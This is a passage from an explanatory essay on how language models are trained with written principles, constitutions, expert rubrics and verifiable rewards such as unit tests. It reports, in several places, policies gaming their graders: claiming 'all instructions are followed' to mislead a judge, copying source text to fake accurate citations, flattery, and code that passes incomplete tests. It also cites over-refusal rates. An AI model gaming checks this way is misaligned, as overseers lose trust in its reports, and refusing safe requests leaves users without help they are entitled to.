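Human labels entered at one point. The researchers marked the propositions as true or false for 518 responses and used these to tune the wording of the judge's prompts. The weights came from elsewhere. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses of deliberately different quality, such as one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one that gave the user the forbidden content. The rules already determined their order, so nobody had to rank them. For every pair in which response $a$ should beat response $b$, the fitting procedure reduced

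$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,a)\big)$$

The loss is zero once $a$ scores at least one point higher than the other response. Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and the helpfulness reward model scores a polite refusal at 0.2, a judgmental refusal at 0.4 and full compliance at 1.5, so the worst response scores highest. Suppose also that the weights are +1.5 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −2 for complying, and that the judge is certain of its answers. The totals become 1.7, 0.4 and −0.5. The polite refusal scores 1.3 higher than the judgmental one, so that pair adds no loss. The judgmental refusal scores only 0.9 higher than compliance, so that pair adds 0.1 and the fitting adjusts the weights a little more.

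Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 for each type of response. The researchers specify which responses should score higher than others, and the fitting finds weights that produce that order, so they don't have to choose a penalty for each fault.

Mu and colleagues compared a model trained with rule-based rewards to one trained on safety labels from annotators who had worked with similar policies for months. The model trained on annotators' labels produced no disallowed content but refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The model trained with rule-based rewards refused about 3% of those requests and produced disallowed content about 3% of the time. The test was small, with only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal, and the researchers judged the outputs themselves, though without knowing which model had written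 them.

In the researchers' first attempt to use human labels, the model refused every safe request in the test set. The annotators had detailed guidelines, but their data contained too few examples of a refusal ranked low on a safe request, so the reward model never learned that such refusals were bad. The researchers had to repair the dataset. Because a reward model can fail to learn a rule that annotators understand, the team fed the judge's answers directly into the reward.

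This only works with a capable judge. The largest model the team tried, about the size of GPT-4, was right about 94% of the propositions in the 518 labelled responses. A much smaller one was right about 68%, and the smallest about 44%. Anthropic's researchers had likewise found that larger models were better at identifying harm. This helps explain why written principles began to replace ratings when they did. People could have written the same rules years earlier, but they had no software that could apply them.

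### Teaching the policy text itself

In Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards, training doesn't teach the policy the rules as text. The model learns from examples, labels and scores that somebody derived from the rules, and has to infer the standard behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents a way to teach the standard directly. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. The training has four steps:

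1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Software places the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in front of a prompt, and a model writes out its reasoning about the policy, followed by an answer.
3. A judge that also has the policy filters the results. The software deletes the policy text from each prompt, and developers fine-tune the model on the remaining prompt, reasoning and answer.
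4. Reinforcement learning follows, with the same judge scoring the attempts.

The deletion makes the model learn the policy. During fine-tuning, it has to produce reasoning that refers to a document it can no longer read, so it must store the content in its weights.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asked how a porn site could take payments that the police couldn't trace. The user wrote the request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request, identified the aim of evading the police and recalled the policy on helping people break the law. It then refused.

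People wrote the policy, but no person wrote or labelled any of the answers or reasoning. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at resisting attempts to trick it, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much this method contributed. Using the same judge to filter examples and assign rewards is also a risk, because if it misreads a passage of the policy, the error will affect both.

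*SAVeR²* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, provides some direct evidence that written guidelines help an LLM judge. It compared the judge's scores with human annotations and found a smaller average error when the judge had guidelines for the response. This comparison required human scores, although the training didn't use them.

### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

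The documents used in this kind of training have become long, and the companies now publish them. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article about the ethicists who shape Claude, gives its length as 84 pages, and *Claude’s new constitution* (Willison, 2026) gives it as over 35,000 tokens. Part of the text may already have been familiar to people who follow the company closely. Willison recounts that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025, and that Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed the company used it in training.

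*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, followed by "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Askell and Joe Carlsmith are the lead authors. The document is mainly for Claude to read, and most of it explains reasons and priorities.

This deliberately departs from the earlier constitution, which listed separate principles. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, and they keep a few absolute prohibitions. They worry mainly about how a model generalises from other rules. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the user.

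Anthropic says that it uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude models use the text to generate several kinds of training data:

- material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- responses in line with its values
- rankings of possible responses.

The rankings are the most similar to the harm labels from 2022. The material for learning the constitution resembles deliberative alignment because the model learns the text as well as its consequences. Anthropic's announcement gives no quantities, including how many rankings people still make.

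OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI placed a new version in the public domain, along with prompts for testing models against it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further revisions in September, October and December 2025 and August 2026, and another followed in October 2026.

The Spec has no named lead authors. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. The Spec is written mainly for people, including employees, users and policymakers. OpenAI says that it trains models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it, but calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". The document leaves out the training recipe, so a reader can't tell which passages,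 if any, a judge applies during training. OpenAI adds that different kinds of behaviour need different training techniques. It says that one of these, deliberative alignment, helps with the problem of models generalising in unintended ways but doesn't fully solve it.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in its latest revision, dated 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to exercise judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and notes that OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance.

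OpenAI's update to its Model Spec looks like a step towards Anthropic's approach, though perhaps a small one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. That is a serious fault in a text meant to guide judgement, because readers most need guidance in hard cases.

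Models may not yet meet a published standard. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. In October, the company said that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

### A few authors in place of many raters

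Two lead authors at Anthropic now have more influence on Claude than any single crowdworker ever had. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Abiri (2024) objects that when a company writes the principles for a system many people rely on, it makes political choices on their behalf and asks them to trust it. Abiri grants that published principles are easier to scrutinise than hidden ones. But readers can't tell from them why a model gave a particular answer, and the people affected had no say in writing them.

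The public had no say in InstructGPT's training in 2022 either, since OpenAI's researchers chose the contract raters and wrote their instructions. A published constitution is an improvement in this respect, because outsiders can at least read it and identify what they disagree with.

When the instructions didn't cover a case, human raters used their own judgement. Under a constitution, the LLM judge decides those cases, and its interpretation of words like "harmful" comes from its own training. So the objection that a few authors gained influence is correct, but it leaves out the influence the model gained.

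Abiri's remedy is for the public to write the constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers of the most advanced models would then have to use it in training if they wanted to operate in that jurisdiction. Bai and colleagues had already called their own principles fairly ad hoc and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Mu and colleagues treated the design of the policy as outside the scope of their work and assumed that the relevant stakeholders had already deliberated over it.

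Companies have so far consulted outsiders without giving the public the power to decide that Abiri has in mind. OpenAI revised some of the Model Spec's wording in September 2025 after gathering public input through its "collective alignment" process, but its own staff still approve the final text. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on its constitution, and says it will probably consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions.

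Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that training can do what developers claim. A citizens' assembly could agree on every sentence of a constitution and still get a model that behaves differently from what it describes, either because the judge applied a sentence in a way the assembly hadn't intended or because the policy learned something else from the scores.

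## Rubrics written for individual prompts

Someone writing a rubric for a single prompt can name the date, drug or warning that a good answer should include. This leaves the judge less to interpret than a constitution does, but every new prompt needs a new rubric.

Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys their use with language models, at first to evaluate finished models and later to train new ones.

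### From criteria to a reward

The author gives each criterion a weight, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. An LLM judge then gives a yes/no verdict on every criterion. Software adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the highest total it could have reached:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

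Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise. The denominator includes only positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

Suppose a user writes: "I've taken ibuprofen every day for two weeks for my back, and today my stools are black and sticky. Should I take an antacid?" A doctor might write these five criteria:

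| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get medical care today | +10 | yes | no |
| Explains that such stools can mean internal bleeding | +8 | yes | yes |
| Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen | +7 | yes | yes |
| Asks about blood thinners and other medicines | +5 | no | yes |
| Calls the symptom probably harmless | −8 | no | yes |
| **Total out of 30** | | **25** | **12** |
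| **Reward** | | **0.83** | **0.40** |

Each answer meets three of the four positive criteria, so counting those alone would rate them equally, but the weights and the penalty put A well ahead.

An answer that only called the symptom harmless would total −8, for a reward of −0.27. Some developers raise negative rewards to 0, which simplifies the scale but gives a dangerous answer the same reward as a useless one. An algorithm such as GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between attempts, then treats the two answers alike.

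*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project on following complicated instructions, combined the verdicts differently, giving a reward of 1 to responses that met every criterion and 0 to all others. Under that rule, A and B would both get 0. The model trained this way fully satisfied 58.1% of test rubrics, compared with 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. But the test also gave no credit for partial success, which gave the all-or-nothing rule an advantage.

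### HealthBench and its physicians

The best-known collection of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. OpenAI built it to evaluate models on health questions, not to train them. According to the health-industry site HLTH (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and HealthBench contains 5,000 simulated conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to TechRound, and a grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges whether responses meet the criteria.

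Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench rubrics to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the criteria it used, 85% were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid.

OpenAI published 29,511 responses that physicians had graded, so anyone can test how reliably a judge applies such criteria by comparing its verdicts with the physicians'. The usual measure is macro F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a judge can't score well by always answering "met". A perfect score is 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.5 at best.

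Physicians don't agree with one another very well on this measure. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a project to build medical models, researchers ran Google's Gemma-4-31B as the judge on the whole set. It scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench with a much smaller sample of 52 conversations, judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674, lower than the physicians' 0.728 among themselves. The larger sample deserves more weight, and a good judge seems to be roughly as reliable as one more physician.

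However, the physicians graded that set only on the 34 consensus criteria. Judges may behave differently on the conversation-specific criteria, which make up most of a rubric. In the *MeditronFO* tests, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on these criteria and stricter on the consensus ones.

A judge that is lenient on one kind of criterion matters more for training than one that is strict across the board, because the policy can gain by concentrating on that kind. Taking the same amount off every attempt at a prompt doesn't change how the attempts rank. In *MedPsy* (2026), three judges applied the same physicians' criteria and gave quite different scores, but they ranked the project's released models in the same order. This supports using such judges to compare finished models. It is less reassuring about single attempts at one prompt, where the differences may be smaller and errors aren't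 averaged out over thousands of prompts.

### How experts write a rubric

The guidelines for *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research assistants on everyday and professional tasks, illustrate what rubric writers have to do. Experts wrote 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task, and weighted each by its importance to the user's request. Each criterion had to support a pass/fail verdict on its own, and criteria could not overlap. About 40% name a particular number, event or document for the judge to look for.

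Such precision can penalize good answers to open-ended requests. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and the rubric names one hotel, a response that recommends an equally good one fails. The guidelines therefore make criteria about specific examples optional unless the prompt requires them. They also recommend objective criteria and make any unavoidable criteria about taste optional. Following these guidelines makes verdicts more reliable, partly by giving less weight to taste, where Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful.

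For AdvancedIF, Meta hired experts through the data company Surge. In the multi-turn tasks, an expert talked with a model and then added a final instruction. The team kept only prompts on which the model's last response failed. The expert who wrote the prompt also wrote the rubric, so that the criteria would reflect what the expert had meant, and other people reviewed it over several rounds. The rubric for one conversation about hiking trails had seven criteria, including whether the response recommends five to eight hikes and whether each trail's name is in a bold, italic and underlined header.

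The finished benchmark has 1,645 conversations and roughly 12,400 criteria. Like HealthBench, it is an evaluation, but other researchers soon used it for training. This is easy because the judge's rubric scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### The price of a verdict

In *Autorubric*, which presents a software toolkit for grading with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small open model for 50 steps on four fifths of AdvancedIF's 402 single-turn prompts and kept the rest for validation. The prompts have an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each.

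At each step the policy attempted 32 prompts eight times each, for a total of 12,800 episodes. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, checked each criterion in a separate call, which took about 95,000 calls. Judging cost about $12, or roughly a hundredth of a cent per verdict and a tenth of a cent per episode. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 estimate for human labels, at the US minimum wage, works out to about 0.7 cents for each comparison of two very short clips.

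The $12 doesn't include the experts' work, which is a one-off cost. The judge applied each training criterion about 40 times in this run, and another team can reuse the same rubrics and pay only for the judge.

The gains were modest. On the 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because they come from the best of ten checkpoints, which Rao and Callison-Burch chose using the same 81 prompts. When they generated fresh responses and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

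### Models as drafters

Because verdicts are so easy to get, writing the rubrics becomes the bottleneck. Meta's team considered it impractical to have people write one for every prompt in a large training set, so they collected thousands of expert rubrics through Surge and trained a Llama 4 model to write more. They tested the model on prompts it hadn't trained on, comparing its criteria with the ones experts had written. Training raised its F1 score from 0.639 to 0.790. F1 here combines the share of the model's criteria that the experts also wrote and the share of the experts' criteria that the model's rubrics included.

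People also produced the judge's training data. Surge's annotators read model responses, decided whether each one met each criterion and explained why. Meta trained the judge on data from about 19,000 prompts, which raised its agreement with human verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728, roughly matching OpenAI's o3-mini. People were still reading and rating outputs, as they had for InstructGPT, but their ratings now trained a judge that checked responses against criteria instead of a reward model.

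In early experiments, the policy learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. He et al. added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd self-evaluation and one against responses that break off mid-sentence, and report that this fixed the problem. With the full method, the model's score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%.

Other projects require less human work for each prompt. In some, a model works out the criteria from a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an influential early paper, calls for rubrics grounded in expert guidance but accepts "high-quality proxies" for the experts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), experts write comments in the margins of documents, and software turns these into general criteria. This method suits experts who can spot a fault more easily than they can write a rule against it.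 One rubric for research proposals grew from five items to nine. The refined rubrics covered more of the experts' own criteria in five of six fields, but they also included slightly more inappropriate ones.

People can also check a sample of drafts. For *C2* (2026), researchers read 80 rubrics a model wrote before special training and 80 it wrote afterward, without knowing which were which. They looked for faults such as missing constraints, irrelevant criteria and contradictions. Training improved the rubrics overall, but the number that were too restrictive rose from 10 to 15. *APTER* (2026) gives the review to a model as well, prompting it to sort draft criteria into "keep", "modify" and "delete".

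In the most automated methods, people design only the procedure for writing rubrics. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model drafts criteria in several roles, such as linguist and AI researcher, and is then prompted to merge the lists. The researchers wrote the role descriptions, but the expertise comes from the model. Telling a model it is a senior linguist may lead it to consider aspects it would otherwise leave out, but doesn't give it a linguist's knowledge.

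Omissions are the main danger in drafted rubrics. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A model's draft rubric checked only the name of the capital, so the response got full marks, and even a perfect judge using that rubric would have given the same score.

Their remedy is to attack the rubric before training begins:

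1. A model writes a bad response that meets every criterion.
2. A separate judge confirms that the response has a serious defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The software accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

This repeats for up to seven rounds. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was already known to be better. Rubrics that a model drafted in a single pass picked the better response 70.1% of the time, and the revised rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. No person writes or repairs these rubrics, but the test still needed an independent source for which response was better. Without such pairs, a developer would have only the models' own judgment as evidence that the rubrics had improved.

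### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric also wears out, because a criterion that every attempt meets no longer affects the comparison between them.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *DR Tulu* by replacing some of the criteria during training. The project, led from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained DR Tulu, a small open model that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, software searched the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 wrote a starting rubric from the results. The criteria in this starting rubric stayed in place throughout training.

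At every training step, GPT-4.1 also compared the policy's latest answers and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded a strength missing from the existing rubric, such as a relevant fact in one answer. Others penalised bad behaviour, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. A smaller model then applied the active criteria, and the software ranked them by how much their scores varied between answers. A criterion that four answers all pass has a standard deviation of 0, so the software drops it. If two pass and two fail, the standard deviation is 0.5, the highest possible for yes/no verdicts, and the criterion is likely to stay.

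How much answers vary on a criterion measures its usefulness for training, not its importance. A criterion requiring a warning that every answer already includes could be dropped from the active list, and the policy could later stop giving the warning without losing marks. The permanent starting criteria protect against this only if they include the warning.

Shao and colleagues tested the parts separately. After 500 steps of training with one general rubric for all questions, the average score on four benchmarks was almost unchanged, moving from 54.7 to 54.8. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question from memory raised it to 55.6, and rubrics based on a web search raised it to 56.7. In longer runs, changing the criteria during training added up to 2 points more. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from good information in the initial rubrics, and less from the later changes.

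People contributed to the training mostly by asking questions. About 5,000 of the roughly 9,000 training prompts came from collections of real users' queries. A model wrote the criteria used in training, but the researchers still relied on rubrics that people had written or verified, in benchmarks such as HealthBench, to test whether the training had worked.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, went further and trained the model that writes the rubrics. For each question, the policy writes $M$ answers and the rubric generator writes $N$ rubrics. A judge scores every answer under every rubric, giving a score $S_{i,j}$ for answer $i$ under rubric $j$. The policy's reward for an answer is its average over the rubrics. Part of the generator's reward is the spread of scores under its rubric:

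$$r_j^{\text{disc}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(S_{i,j}-\bar S_j\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar S_j$ is the average score under rubric $j$. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the spread is about 0.28. If all four score 0.8, the spread is 0 and the generator gets no reward for that part.

On its own, this would reward any criterion that divides the answers, even one about the number of commas. The generator therefore has three further rewards, all with equal weight, for covering different aspects of quality, resembling an existing rubric for the question, and helping the policy revise its answers to score better under that existing rubric. The existing rubrics came from HealthBench. Ding and colleagues used 4,000 conversations from this physician-written evaluation as training material and kept 1,000 hard ones for testing.

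They also tried a version that never saw the physicians' rubrics. These are the results for their smaller model, as percentages:

| Rubrics in training | HealthBench, hard cases | Other medical questions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation only) | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Physicians' rubrics, unchanged | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Changing, tied to physicians' rubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
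| Changing, not tied to them | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

On the hard HealthBench cases, the version without the physicians' rubrics did almost as well as the one tied to them. On the other two tests, it did worse than the model had before reinforcement learning. Human criteria seem to have mattered most for keeping the generator from drifting towards a narrow definition of quality. But using the physicians' rubrics unchanged also hurt performance on those tests, so the benefit came from combining them with criteria that adapt. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they used the same model as judge in training and in the medical tests, which could favour policies that had learned its scoring patterns. With a larger model, the advantage over fixed rubrics on HealthBench was about 4 points instead of 9.

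### Kimi K2's three kinds of rubric

These are mostly research projects. Even the Meta team started from an existing Llama 4 model, which doesn't show that the company uses the method in its products. A clearer case of a developer using rubrics to train a flagship model is Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds:

- core rubrics, which set out the values the company wants in its assistant
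- prescriptive rubrics, intended to eliminate reward hacking
- rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for specific kinds of instruction.

The core rubrics apply across prompts, so they work more like a short constitution. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a commentary on the report, lists "clarity and relevance" among them. A tutorial from the cloud company DigitalOcean adds conversational fluency and objective interaction, and gives a ban on opening with praise as an example of a prescriptive rubric. The ban suggests that flattery was, or could become, an easy way for the policy to get high scores from the judge.

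For this part of training, Moonshot had Kimi K2 use the rubrics to compare its own answers in pairs, rather than using a weighted sum. Moonshot could make some criteria mandatory, but the model could otherwise weigh them against its own judgment of quality, much as InstructGPT's contractors could when they ranked responses.

Moonshot still used preference labels to make Kimi K2 a competent judge initially, training it on a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program could check, hoping that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to writing and open-ended questions.

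## Answer keys, unit tests and task environments

Moonshot could use those results to correct its judge because a program had compared each answer with a fixed standard. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A person supplies a problem and a way to check answers, and a program scores every attempt.

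Tülu 3 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers kept the usual objective, including the penalty for drifting from a reference model, but put a checking function $v$ where the reward model had been:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10 after some pilot experiments. The function needs no training and no preference labels.

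The dataset held 29,946 prompts. Half were maths problems with known answers, 7,473 from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and 7,500 from MATH, a harder collection. The program extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the key. The other half combined an ordinary instruction with a requirement that code can test, such as a length limit. The team had one checking function for each type of requirement, so a single function could serve many prompts.

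Other researchers had already trained models on checked maths answers and on the results of running code. Lambert and colleagues made this the last stage in training a general assistant, after imitation and DPO. In the 8-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, but the average over all the team's tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the program's score, but this made the results noisier, so they used only the program's score. The institute's later reasoning model, which *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, went through the same three stages.

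### Sixteen attempts at one question

Tülu 3's developers used an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward from an unfinished response. That prediction is difficult when a model reasons at length, because the model may later contradict what it has already written. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, gives this as a reason for using GRPO, which drops the additional network and compares attempts at the same question.

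The earlier example with four summaries subtracted the average score from each score. DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The result is called the advantage of attempt $i$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all $G$ attempts at the question.

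Suppose the policy attempts one maths question 16 times, the number DeepSeek used for R1, and 4 attempts are correct. The rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. Training makes the 4 correct attempts more probable and the 12 wrong ones less probable.

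If only 1 attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. A question is useful when the current policy sometimes gets it right and sometimes gets it wrong, because if every attempt receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero.

The advantages then enter this objective:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

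Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability when the policy produced it. It starts at 1 and changes as training adjusts the weights. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a correct attempt from the example contributes 1.73 at first and 2.08 once it has become 20% more probable. Beyond that point its contribution stops growing, which prevents a single batch of attempts from changing the policy too much. DeepSeek used a far looser limit in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, setting $\varepsilon$ to 10, because a tight limit can stop many tokens from contributing.

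Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, whatever it contributed. R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. A model that guessed at random on a four-option question would get about 4 of 16 attempts right, and those lucky guesses would receive the same credit as correct answers reached by sound reasoning.

### What people and models supplied for DeepSeek-R1

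DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, an experiment in which it skipped imitation and trained a base model using only rewards computed by programs. One reward was for a correct answer and the other was for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added imitation, reward models and some human editing. These are the main materials that *DeepSeek-R1* lists:

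| Material | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maths questions with answers | 26,000 | Exams and competitions |
| Programming problems | 17,000 | Programming competitions |
| Bugs to fix, with unit tests | 8,000 | Real software projects |
| Logic questions | 15,000 | The web, and software that generates puzzles |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 66,000 | DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model |
| Responses marked safe or unsafe | 106,000 | Annotators not identified |
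| Reasoning examples for imitation | About 600,000 | An intermediate version of R1, with wrong answers removed |

(DeepSeek's own summary gives 17,000 for programming problems and bug fixes combined, which conflicts with its more detailed description.)

People had written most of the maths and programming questions for students and contestants. DeepSeek used the existing maths answers as its answer key. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

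Competition programming needed more preparation, because the websites Codeforces and AtCoder publish problems but the tests they use to judge entries weren't available. For 7,655 of these problems, DeepSeek had its model V2.5 write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs large enough to make an inefficient solution run out of time. DeepSeek then checked the tests against old submissions, presumably by human contestants. It removed any test that a known correct submission failed, and from the rest it selected sets that caught submissions known to be wrong.

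For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, as contractors had done for InstructGPT. DeepSeek told the model to write its own answer to the prompt, compare two candidate answers with it, and choose a verdict on a five-level scale. DeepSeek ran every comparison four times and shuffled the order of the candidates, since a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. It kept the pairs with a clear difference in average score. It also made sure the preferred and rejected answers were of similar length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long answers.

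Annotators labeled the 106,000 safety examples according to written guidelines, but DeepSeek doesn't identify the annotators in its description of the dataset. These labels could be the largest set of human ratings in R1's training, or a model could have produced them.

Human annotators worked on R1's style. They rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning to sound more natural and conversational. DeepSeek gave these rewrites as examples to a model, which rewrote more of the reasoning, and people then checked the model's versions. Annotators also checked the reasoning that a model had added to examples of writing, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek says the style was mainly a product decision, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It acknowledges that the style may also lead users to trust the model too much.

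To reduce language mixing, DeepSeek added another reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. The reward made R1 slightly worse at solving problems, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read. That preference couldn't have come from an answer key, which covers only the final answer.

### A bug and its tests

The 8,000 bug-fixing problems use a kind of verifier that has since become central to training coding models. Suppose a hotel's booking software calculates the length of a stay by subtracting the arrival date's day of the month from the departure date's. It correctly gets 2 nights for 10 to 12 March, but for 30 January to 2 February it gets 2 − 30 = −28 nights and rejects the booking. Someone reports the problem, and the policy receives the report and the repository, the folder containing the project's code.

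The grader runs two groups of unit tests on the policy's revised code. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the change. The only one here checks that 30 January to 2 February is 3 nights. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. One checks that 10 to 12 March is 2 nights, and another checks that the software still rejects a stay that starts on 12 March and ends on 10 March. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

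| Attempt | 30 Jan–2 Feb is 3 nights | 10–12 March is 2 nights | Impossible stay rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts full calendar dates | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Does the same, but deletes the rule against impossible stays | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| Adds 31 if the stay runs into the next month | pass | pass | pass | 1 |

The last attempt is wrong because it counts April as having 31 days instead of 30. A stay from 27 April to 2 May comes out as 2 − 27 + 31 = 6 nights instead of 5, so the guest pays for an extra night. No test covers April, so this attempt gets the same reward as the correct one.

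The author of the tests has decided what the correct result is in three cases, and that nothing else will affect the score. The policy can fix the bug in any way that passes the tests. It gets no extra reward for readable code and no penalty for errors on dates outside the tests. A unit test checks only what its author thought of, while InstructGPT's contractors could mark down a response for a fault that nobody had anticipated.

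Tests can also be too strict. A correct fix could fail if a test required a particular error message that wasn't in the bug report. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai adds such requirements to the task description so that it matches the tests.

Developers of language models rarely need to write these tests from scratch. When programmers fix a bug in a public project, they often submit the fix and new tests together in a pull request, a proposed change to the code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek searched millions of these requests on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Software and a model kept those with a clear description of the problem, a fix and a set of tests. A model then installed whatever each project needed to run.

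DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the programmers' own fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. For the hotel software, this check would show that the correct solution passes the tests, but not that the solution that adds 31 also passes.

### How many tasks models now write

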